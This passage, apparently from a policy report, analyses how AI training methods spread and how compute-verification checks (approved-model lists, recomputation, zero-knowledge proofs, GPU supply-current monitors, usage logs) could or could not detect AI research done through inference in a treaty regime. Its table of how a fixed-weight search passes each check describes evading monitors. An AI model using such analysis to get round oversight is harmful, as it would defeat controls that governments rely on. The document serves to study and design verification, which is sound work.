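| Multi-token prediction | Researchers at Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Yes |
| Muon, an optimiser | Jordan and colleagues, late 2024 | Moonshot AI, February 2025; Zhipu AI, July 2025; DeepSeek, 2026 | Yes |
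| Long reasoning before an answer | OpenAI's o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek's preview, 20 November 2024; DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | No |

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several tokens ahead instead of only the next one. The technique went from a paper to a leading Chinese model in about eight months, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) kept it unchanged.

Muon is the best example of a large gain in a small package. Most developers had used an optimiser called AdamW for nearly a decade. AdamW scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Muon treats the adjustments to a layer as a matrix, X, and evens it out so that a few strong directions don't dominate. The version in *Muon* (2025), a study of its costs and benefits, does this by repeating one step five times:

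X ← 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

In that study, Muon needed only 48 to 52 per cent of the FLOP that AdamW needed to reach the same error, and the advantage grew slightly with model size. One line of algebra therefore roughly doubled A compared with AdamW. If the gain held at 10^24 FLOP, it would cut the two-year run on 16 H100s to one year. The exact saving depends on how well the researchers tuned AdamW.

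*MuonAll* (2025) reports that the researchers who first scaled Muon up to large models had to add weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, and adjust the size of the updates. They tested the result by training a model with 3 billion active weights on 5.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^23 FLOP. Under the draft agreement, that run would have needed written approval. A ceiling on training can therefore delay the work of adapting a method to large models, even if it can't stop people from learning about the method. But once someone publishes the changes, others can use them without having to work them out themselves.

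*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a refinement that applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of several parallel units that relate tokens to one another. It reports that this works better than the original version and cites GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K3 as further evidence, so three competing companies had tested the same refinement by September 2026.

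Methods also reach companies with much less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Zhipu's smaller budget made experiments harder to run, but it could still use Muon without repeating the experiments that others had published.

The reasoning case is more surprising because OpenAI had not published its method. Ten weeks after o1-preview, DeepSeek released a preview model that performed about as well, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. The finished DeepSeek-R1 followed two months later. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, describes it as the first model to publicly match o1, before any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta did.

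This doesn't show that anyone obtained OpenAI's secrets, because DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, and o1-preview had shown everyone that it was worth pursuing. DeepSeek also had substantial resources, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Three of the richest AI companies took longer than DeepSeek, so o1's release alone probably didn't make copying easy.

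The cases also give a biased picture of how fast methods spread, because a method that a company has kept secret can't appear in the table. Two of the three were published from the start. The cases show that a good method can reach competitors within a few months, but not how often this happens when the owner tries to protect it. But even keeping a method secret for two years would delay its spread for only part of an agreement meant to last many years.

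### What companies do to protect their methods

At a Council on Foreign Relations *CEO Speaker Series* event in March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI companies have "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", that he was sure people were trying to steal them, and that they might be succeeding. He gave no example, and he had a reason to stress the danger because he was asking for government help. The Muon optimizer makes his description of the secrets plausible.

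The security measures Anthropic announced with Claude Opus 4 include more than 100 controls, and the company says they focus on protecting model weights. Some, such as limits on which software can run on staff computers, probably protect methods too, but the limit on outgoing traffic does very little to protect methods. *Lock Down the Labs*, an earlier essay from Situational Awareness, urged companies to guard both weights and algorithmic secrets against foreign governments.

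Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for methods. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice, such as sharing information only with people who need it. The third adds formal secrecy classes and programmes to detect disloyal staff. The fifth is meant to resist the most capable states. Staff would work only in isolated buildings, face travel restrictions and perhaps live on site, and no one could have access to more than one of the most secret areas of research. Preparing all this could take years.

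These levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts, mostly in security. Only one had a background in AI research, so the group may not have been well placed to estimate how much the restrictions would slow researchers down. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about whether the benefits of the strictest measures justify the lost productivity.

RAND's framework is for a company guarding its own secrets, but an inference-only facility has customers, who may want to publish what their agents find or use it elsewhere. The framework's fifth level forbids sharing a protected method outside approved places, so a facility that followed it could not return a research agent's answer to an outside customer. It could run such agents only for people working inside, and those people would still remember the results when they left.

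## What facility checks can show about research done by inference

If a facility can't keep a discovery from leaving in its answers, inspectors might still hope to detect the research that produced it. But most checks proposed for inference-only facilities were designed to detect whether the chips are training a model, rather than research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into confirming that declared work is what the operator claims and confirming that no undeclared work is going on. It describes six largely independent ways to do this for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and outside sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff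 and national intelligence. The technical methods still need a lot of research before states could rely on them, while the ones that depend on people could start sooner.

### Approved models and slower connections

The simplest check is to compare the models a facility runs with a list of those it may run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that developers give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to each version of a model. This is a short code calculated from the weights. It reveals nothing about them, but changing even one weight produces a different code, so inspectors can tell whether a facility has loaded an approved model. The proposal also covers models that a company uses only internally, as well as scaffolds, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools.

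The slower cables described earlier would slow the exchange of corrections between racks. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of corrections is 1 terabyte at one byte per weight. Sending it takes 2.5 seconds at 400 gigabytes a second but almost three hours at 100 megabytes a second, and a conventional training run needs many thousands of these exchanges.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds further measures, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. It estimates that any one of them would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that adapting the algorithms would take at least a year "absent rapid AI-driven R&D". But research agents in the same facilities could shorten that time by finding training methods that need less communication.

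### Recomputing and proving outputs

An inspector can confirm that an approved model wrote an answer by running the model again on the same prompt. This takes far fewer computing resources than generating the answer. A model has to write its tokens one after another, but an inspector who already has the whole text can process all the tokens at once, which uses the chip far more efficiently. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking inference on computers whose owners don't trust each other, reduces the resources needed to about 1 per cent of those used for the original inference.

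Inspectors also need only a sample. If a fraction f of the outputs came from something other than the approved model, the chance of finding at least one of them among n random outputs is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 0.1 per cent, checking 5,000 outputs gives a 99.3 per cent chance of detection. Rounding can differ slightly between runs, as it does between kernels, so inspectors need either software that gives identical results every time or a tolerance for small differences. They also need somewhere to recompute the outputs. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can physically secure, because whoever controls the cluster could otherwise see the model and the customers' prompts.

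With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector doesn't need to see the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider first commits to a model, then produces a mathematical proof that this model generated a particular response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

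*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 | About 110 tokens per second |
| Computation per GPU, relative to ordinary inference | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
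| Preparation | 39 minutes per model, enough for some 16 million requests |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

Proving every response would take far too much computation for a large service. Proving one in a thousand, chosen at random after the facility has sent the responses, would add only 7 to 9 per cent to the computation. The software is still a prototype. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but does not guarantee that the protocol, the paper and the running code match exactly.

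Recomputation and proofs apply only to outputs that the facility declares. They can't rule out other work on the same chips, so inspectors also need some way to measure everything the chips do.

### Measuring a chip's supply current

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one such measure. He recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training or running inference. He used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the current from outside. He then fitted a statistical model to only the idle and inference recordings, which represented permitted work. The model flags anything that doesn't match them, so inspectors don't need examples of every kind of forbidden work.

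The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

At that rate, a facility with 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, since a large training run occupies thousands of chips at once.

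A more serious weakness is that the method depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of legitimate idle time, which everyone would notice. But a corrupted recording can also make the monitor miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Someone independent would have to supervise the recording, and probably supervise a new one whenever the facility changed its chips or software.

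### An honest search under these checks

Suppose a customer wants a better optimiser and runs the search budgeted above, with 10,000 candidates of 20,000 tokens each. The customer uses an approved model in a monitored facility, declares the work as inference and tests the candidates elsewhere.

| Check | What it establishes | What happens to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list of models | The facility is running a permitted model | It passes, because the weights never change |
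| Slow connections | The racks can't exchange corrections quickly | It continues as before, because all its text comes to about 800 megabytes, or eight seconds of traffic at the lower speed |
| Recomputed sample | The approved model wrote the outputs | It passes, because the model did write the code |
| Cryptographic proof | The same, with the weights kept secret | It passes, even if the facility has to prove every token |
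| Supply current | The chip's activity resembles declared work | It should pass, because it is declared work |

The proofs would be inexpensive at this scale. At FlashProve's speed, proving all 200 million tokens would take about 505 H100-hours, or $1,260 at the rental price of $2.50 per hour assumed earlier. The proofs would give inspectors excellent evidence that the search was inference.

Measuring the amount of inference would not reveal the search either. The search needs about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is 28 hours on one H100 at 40 per cent of peak speed. A facility with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day, so the search would use about 0.01 per cent of a day's capacity.

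Some searches would fail the checks. TTT-Discover, for example, changes the model's weights as it runs, so the model would stop matching its entry on the approved list. The current monitor should flag any testing of training recipes inside the facility. It might also flag the timing of new kernels, or AlphaEvolve's search for matrix-multiplication methods, whose arithmetic resembles training. These would be false alarms if the agreement allowed such work. The checks can therefore affect where people test their candidates and exclude searches that retrain the model, but people can still use a monitored facility to generate all the ideas for an ordinary search with fixed weights.

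This limitation comes from the rule being checked, so more accurate sensors would not remove it. Baker and colleagues make the general point that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on training operations, doesn't establish that the rule addresses the danger behind it, so that needs separate evidence.

### Finding out what the inference is for

Inspectors need to know the purpose of a request to recognise it as research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe records that would make this possible. An AI company would log each customer's account, the model, the type of chip, the time and the number of tokens. It would also keep the transcript, except for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which it stores no prompts or answers. When its own staff used models, the company would also record which AI research jobs each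 session launched. Each job's entry would include its code, its datasets and the agent that started it. AI systems and people would then sort the work by whether it advances AI capabilities, though the boundary is hard to define.

An AI company's logs would reveal much more about its own research than about its customers'. When the company's agent proposes a training recipe and starts an experiment to test it, the log links the recipe to the experiment. An outside customer may run the tests on other computers, in which case the company has only the prompts and answers. Under a zero-data-retention agreement it doesn't have those either, and an auditor would see only that the account used a lot of tokens.

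There are five main ways to use or supplement this information, and each has costs.

| Measure | Privacy | Commercial secrecy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and outputs | Exposes personal conversations | Exposes code, plans and the discovery itself | Many for kernels and general algorithms, fewer for training recipes |
| Classifying work without its text | Reveals who uses the service, when and how much | Reveals the size and timing of projects | Many, because ordinary programming agents also make long runs of similar requests |
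| Logging tool use | May reveal the files and services that people use | Reveals experiments and often their results | Fewer when the tests run in the same facility |
| Refusals built into approved models | Little cost, because nobody has to read anything | Little cost | Students, engineers and safety researchers can't get help with legitimate work |
| Limits on who may use research agents | Requires proof of identity | May require firms to describe their projects | Legitimate users wait for approval or never get it |

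Reading the text is the most informative check. A prompt from a search for training recipes would typically contain a training script, its earlier scores and a request to improve them, so a language model could recognise it fairly easily. Requests for faster kernels are harder to identify as AI research, because engineers who simulate weather or process images also want faster matrix operations. Requests for better packing rules are ambiguous too, since they could come from a warehouse operator.

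Even an accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms if prohibited research were rare. If one in 1,000 programming sessions were prohibited research, a million sessions would include 1,000 of them. A classifier that caught 95 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 950 sessions correctly and 9,990 wrongly. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take people about 1,800 hours. A stricter threshold would reduce the work but miss more of the prohibited research.

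The facility could protect privacy by running the classifier itself and showing reviewers only the flagged sessions. Commercial secrets would still be at risk, because the flagged sessions are the ones most likely to contain a valuable discovery. Under the draft agreement, the reviewers could be American or Chinese inspectors, so reading the outputs could help spread the methods it was meant to control. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can compromise sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

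Building refusals into the models avoids this, and is probably the cheapest of the five measures. A developer would train an approved model to decline work on AI training methods. This would change the weights, so the new version would need approval too, but the training should take far less than the 10^23 FLOP that the draft allows for post-training. Refusals are unreliable, however, and broad ones would also block people who are learning how neural networks work. They also can't affect models people have already downloaded, though 16 unmonitored H100s could run a trillion-weight model for only a few agents at a time.

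Limits on users make the most sense for the strongest models, especially those that a company uses only internally. But a company's internal use is hard to separate from what customers do. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers a rule that would delay a company's internal use of its new models. Auditors would have to check that nobody was using the publicly available version for AI research and bringing the results back into the company, and that the company wasn't doing its research with a competitor's models.

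Staff can sometimes provide information that the records lack, since the people who order a search generally know what it is for. But Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. Research agents reduce the number of people involved, because one person can start a search that would once have needed a team, and nobody else at the facility has to know its purpose.

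### Relying on inference-only verification

*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 1 December 2026) argues against putting all or most technical and political bets on checks of this kind. Lui sees growing interest in prioritizing them. AI Futures' *AI 2040*, for example, would verify inference first and training later. She thinks inference-only verification is useful and that work on it should continue. She contrasts it with training verification, which would allow some training and check that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. She thinks this is arguably harder technically, and she doesn't recommend rushing into it either.

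The case for starting with inference is mostly practical. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical verification tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on, which would make a treaty less costly and, in his view, more likely. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that early checks could be enough if they gave a year of protection, because governments would be developing better verification in the meantime.

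That is a good argument for building the inference checks first, but it assumes that not too much changes while they are in use. Lifland argues that delaying training without slowing software research creates a "software overhang", a stock of better methods that nobody has yet used. Progress could then come in a burst when large training runs resume, and the methods could spread or be stolen before that. If methods kept improving at the 2024 pace during a three-year pause, the first large run afterward would get the 23-fold gain calculated earlier all at once. The actual gain would probably be somewhat smaller, because nobody could have tested the new methods at full scale.

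Training verification alone would not reveal research done by inference, because inspectors could confirm that every training run stayed below its limit and still not know that an approved model nearby was designing the recipe for the next one. Verification could help inspectors monitor the tests of new recipes, though, if the facility is allowed to do some training under inspection. Banning all training there would mean that those tests run only on chips that nobody monitors.

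## Rules on AI research itself

Since chip checks can't distinguish AI research from other inference, an agreement may also need rules about the research itself. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues forbids much of this research, while AI Futures' *AI 2040* would make nearly all of it public. An agreement could also let methods improve, lowering its limits on training to compensate.

### What the draft agreement forbids

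Article VIII of the draft restricts five kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed
- ways to train on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or to get around the FLOP limits
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
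- faster or more efficient chip designs

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. First, steady algorithmic progress of threefold a year would soon make small clusters dangerous. Second, a single discovery can bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Third, a different approach to AI might need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

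The agreement's technical body would sort restricted research into banned and controlled work. Governments would have to prevent banned research, monitor controlled research, and share the controlled research with the technical body. They also could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Because of the rule on hosting, a government that let an inference-only data centre run an agent on banned research would arguably break the agreement, even if the customer and the test chips were in other countries.

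Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. The draft's wording settles only some of the cases described earlier.

| Find | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Muon, which roughly halves training compute | Restricted |
| A training method that tolerates slow connections | Restricted |
| Twenty changes that together make training 11 per cent faster | Unclear, because the saving isn't dramatic |
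| A faster kernel | Unclear, because it saves time but not FLOP |
| A faster algorithm for 3-SAT | Permitted |
| A program that finds patterns in DNA | Permitted |

The unclear cases are a serious gap, because agents mostly find small improvements. Eleven independent gains of 11 per cent would together more than triple A. In their notes, the drafters call for a ban on all research that might make training more efficient, which would close the gap but also prohibit a lot of ordinary engineering.

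The list of approved techniques for monitored training runs is a second barrier. Inspectors could treat an unfamiliar method in the training code as evidence that someone had done restricted research. But the list can't easily cover settings and data. DeepMind's rebalancing of model size and data reduced the compute needed by a factor of two to four using only standard techniques, so a similar improvement could pass inspection.

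### How many people inspectors would have to watch

The draft relies on people to reveal banned research. American and Chinese officials would interview current and former researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to tell from restricted ones. Whistleblowers could claim asylum, and no contract could require them to stay silent. Governments would also use their intelligence services and could request inspections of suspicious sites.

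An inspection requires the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country then has 24 hours to grant access. It could not hide a large data centre in that time, but it could easily delete 100 kilobytes of code.

Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They estimate, partly by counting contributors to published models, that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think only hundreds are critical. The table shows how the work grows with the number of people. It assumes that reviewing one person takes ten staff hours a year, including an interview, and that each reviewer works 1,800 hours a year.

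| Group | Drafters' estimate of its size | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 28 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 390 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 56,000 for 10 million people |

Research agents let some members of the last group do work that used to require the skills of the first. Karpathy's autoresearch needs a page of instructions, a training script and a chip. The drafters' premise therefore no longer holds for tuning recipes and writing kernels. It holds better for new training methods, since the agents in InnovationEval achieved at most 15 per cent of the human method's gain in the stricter comparison. Experts are also still better at telling a real discovery from a lucky result. A ban enforced through interviews would therefore work best against the large, original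 advances that worry the drafters most, as long as agents remain poor at making them.

Whistleblowing also becomes less reliable when fewer people are involved. If each participant has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that someone reports it is 99 per cent in a project with 100 people and 14 per cent in a project with three. The drafters concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. They were referring to unusual approaches to AI, but a small team with rented agents would be just as hard to find.

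### Precedents for controlling knowledge

The strictest precedent Scher and colleagues cite for restricting dangerous knowledge is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about building atomic weapons and producing their fuel Restricted Data by default. The restriction applies even to ideas that private citizens work out for themselves, so people call such information "born secret". A similar law could cover an agent's discovery as soon as the agent wrote it down, without an official having to classify it.

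The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this doctrine violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case as moot after a newspaper published similar information, since the law could then punish the leak but no longer keep the information secret.

Nuclear secrecy also has an advantage that AI secrecy would lack, because someone who understands a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Using a newly published optimiser requires chips, and the draft would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored. The government also ran the first atomic weapons project in secret, whereas much of the relevant knowledge about AI is already in private hands.

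Cryptography is a closer comparison because it too consists of mathematics and code. Until 1996, US arms-export rules treated it as a military item, which held back its development and use by private companies. This suggests that a government can delay the spread of a useful method for years, but probably not forever when many businesses want it. A delay could still help an agreement meant to buy time.

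Two other precedents depend on inventors making themselves known. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can bar patent applicants from disclosing or even using their inventions, and they have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. But nobody needs a patent to use a training recipe. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. Governments could offer similar work to a few thousand AI researchers, but not to everyone who can rent an AI agent.

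### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement.

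The controls would not stop research, and they have two large exceptions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that they cover deploying restricted models abroad but not accessing models through APIs. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases is also exempt. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a Chinese model as a research agent. It is unclear whether a valuable method in the model's answer would count as a restricted export, but officials would have trouble noticing it.

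The exemption for published work makes sense for a country that wants to protect its own secrets, since it gains little from restricting what its rivals can already read. But the same exemption would defeat the purpose of a research ban, because people could exempt a method by publishing it. Muon and multi-token prediction, which spread to leading Chinese companies within months, would both have been exempt.

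### US bills against self-improving AI

Several American politicians want to restrict AI systems that can do AI research, rather than human researchers. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets rules. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they compare the maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also want the United States to seek international agreements on the subject. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

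The bill would also ban systems with any of six traits that could lead to superintelligence, the first of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that the sponsors describe today's models as able to automate such research. The bill forbids possessing or using such systems as well as developing them, so it could outlaw models that the draft agreement would let everyone keep running.

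Banning AI systems that can do AI research avoids having to monitor millions of people. But the ability to improve a training script is hard to separate from the ability to write other software. A strict ban would therefore remove many of the services that an inference-only agreement is meant to preserve, while a loose one would leave the research agents in use.

In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The larger bill uses the term once without defining it, according to Reason. Whether the ban covers the searches discussed here would depend on the definition. An agent with fixed weights that writes a better optimiser does not improve itself, and someone else may use the optimiser to train a different model months later, in another country. To cover this, a law would have to include any significant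 contribution by AI to the training of later models, which is close to the draft agreement's ban on research.

Representative Ro Khanna has planned a third bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. A practical advantage of a temporary ban is that legislators could revise its definition of self-improving AI as they learn what agents can do.

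### Publishing the research

Plan A, the main proposal in *AI 2040*, would make AI research largely public. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They let companies train new models slowly, in jointly monitored data centres, and ensure that most progress comes from more compute. Companies publish their algorithms, code and experiments but keep model weights and much of the training data private. If either government objects to a line of research, the two can discuss it and agree on a ban.

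The plan is mainly meant to let outsiders judge whether AI development is safe. A METR researcher writing for Planned Obsolescence describes how hard this is now. Companies had their lawyers review their answers to METR's written questions, could redact the results, and left little room for open questions about how they trained their models. With full access, outside scientists could look for problems they had not thought to ask about. But the researcher expects governments to settle for something weaker, because openness would wipe out very valuable company secrets and much of the American lead over China.

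One objection is that publication also helps people who ignore the deal. A commenter on AI Futures' announcement of the plan argued that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted secrecy instead, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess AI risks, but was open to them if governments had the will and could limit the harm. Another commenter noted that under joint secrecy, the American and Chinese governments would still have the algorithm, and each could use it without telling the other.

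The authors of the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* accept that published algorithms will probably reach secret projects. Their answer is that protecting methods from the most capable states is extremely difficult, so it is better to slow down their discovery. Their own rough leak estimates give this some support:

| Growth of A inside monitored facilities | Share that leaks | Growth of A outside in three years |
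|---|---|---|
| 2024 pace, everything published | 67% | 8× |
| 2024 pace, researchers can leave a secure area | 47% | 4× |
| Half that pace, everything published | 67% | 2.8× |
| 2024 pace, researchers can't leave | 14% | 1.5× |

Outsiders would get less algorithmic progress from research done at half the pace and fully published than from research done at full speed under ordinary secrecy. For secrecy to give them even less, the researchers would have to be almost completely isolated. The comparison holds only if governments actually slow discovery, and publication could make that harder by giving millions of people with agents better methods to build on.

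The plan also predicts that publication will weaken the incentive to look for new methods, because a company could not keep a discovery from its competitors. This is plausible for secretive companies but less convincing for the field as a whole, since researchers have long published important methods, including the transformer.

The plan has a more specific weakness for inference-only facilities. Agents that do AI research would have to run in the monitored research centres, where their work would become public. But data centres that serve customers would stay private, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, and customers could use models behind the frontier without the operator keeping any record. These models would still refuse some requests, and automatic filters would look for misuse. A customer who got past these safeguards could search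 privately for a better optimiser, starting from everything the research centres had published.

Plan A also leaves the world with many more chips. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* cites Tom Davidson's criticism that this extra compute is "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn it to AI research if the deal collapsed. Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new chips in that case, but neither could destroy the published methods. One alternative is to limit the supply of chips and let methods improve. A participant in the AI Futures discussion guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. That guess depends on how far methods can improve without more experimental compute.

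### Lowering the limits as methods improve

To hold effective compute steady, an agreement has to keep lowering its limits as A grows. When A grows by a factor of g each year, the training ceiling after t years has to be

C = 10^24 × g^(−t)

The other limits shrink at the same rate. This is the schedule for the threefold yearly growth that the drafters assume:

| Years after the start | Training ceiling (FLOP) | Reporting threshold (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster (H100-equivalents) |
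|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.1 × 10^19 | 0.07 |

The cluster limit would become hard to enforce first, because after two and a half years it would fall to a single H100, and inspectors would have to find individual chips in offices and universities. The drafters think even clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The FLOP thresholds would remain easy to write down, but they would do little to restrict recipe searches. In year five, one five-minute test on an H100 would still use only about 1/340 of the reporting threshold.

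Even a research ban that people often break could make the schedule last much longer. If the ban cut the growth of A from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the cluster limit would take almost seven years to reach one H100. If agents instead doubled the pace, so that A grew ninefold a year, it would take 15 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that once academic hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, countries can no longer verify a deal, and that stopping progress completely might require measures that look authoritarian. It therefore favours using the time a deal provides over trying to extend it indefinitely.

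Managers would also have to guess g. If they assumed 1.5 and the true figure was 3, a model trained at the ceiling after three years would have eight times the intended effective compute. If they made the opposite mistake, legitimate users would get an eighth of what the agreement meant to allow.

Any annual schedule would be too slow for a sudden discovery. If another improvement matched the drafters' figure for the transformer, the ceiling would have to be cut immediately from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The draft lets the head of the technical body make such a cut at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the cut lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If they disagreed, the old, higher ceiling would return when the risk had just increased. A safer rule would keep the lower ceiling in place until both countries agreed to raise it.

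The drafters hope to track progress partly by testing models from approved runs. But those runs are limited to approved techniques, so the tests would reveal little about methods developed in secret. A ban on publishing would hide even more. Plan A's openness would give managers much better data for setting the limits. Without that openness, the technical body could run its own searches with the strongest permitted agents, test the results at several sizes and base the limits on what it finds. It would then have to keep its best discoveries from leaking.

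## Limiting how much inference goes to AI research

To enforce a ban on AI research, inspectors have to recognise each banned project, and a project may now be one person with a rented agent. An agreement could instead limit the total computing used for AI research. Inspectors would then measure how a company divides its chips between research and other uses, which is more realistic than judging every prompt. The UN brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors can verify now or soon.

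The most detailed proposals come from an American debate about "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. They are meant for companies that still train new models, but the accounts they call for could also show how much inference a monitored facility uses for research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice and that many of the mechanisms are flawed, but he still expects governments to try it soon.

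### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Lifland wants AI companies to report regularly what they use their chips for, and to let outside auditors check the reports. He calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Dean and Larsen describe how a company would produce one:

1. Log. The company keeps the job records described earlier, with the chip-hours that each job used.
2. Classify. The company converts hours on different chips into H100-equivalents, so 1,000 hours on a chip that does the work of 2.5 H100s count as 2,500. It then separates capabilities work from everything else. The company also estimates its idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks that are not yet in service.
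3. Audit. An outside auditor checks that the jobs match the claimed allocation, and that the company has no other chips at work out of the auditor's sight.
4. Publish. Perhaps every two weeks, the company releases the percentages, its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve.

Each report would also describe about 30 projects that the company says do not advance capabilities. The company would pick them at random, weighted by the compute each project uses. If 5 per cent of that compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would have a 79 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 1 per cent were mislabelled, the chance would be only 26 per cent for one sample, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include one. Readers could still miss a mislabelled project if its description were misleading.

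Lifland argues that nearly every way of pacing AI development, short of switching the chips off, requires accounts of how the chips are used. Even a rule that only requires safety measures depends on these accounts, because a company could drop the measures on chips that nobody monitors. Publishing the accounts is useful but not essential, since a confidential audit could also support a legal limit.

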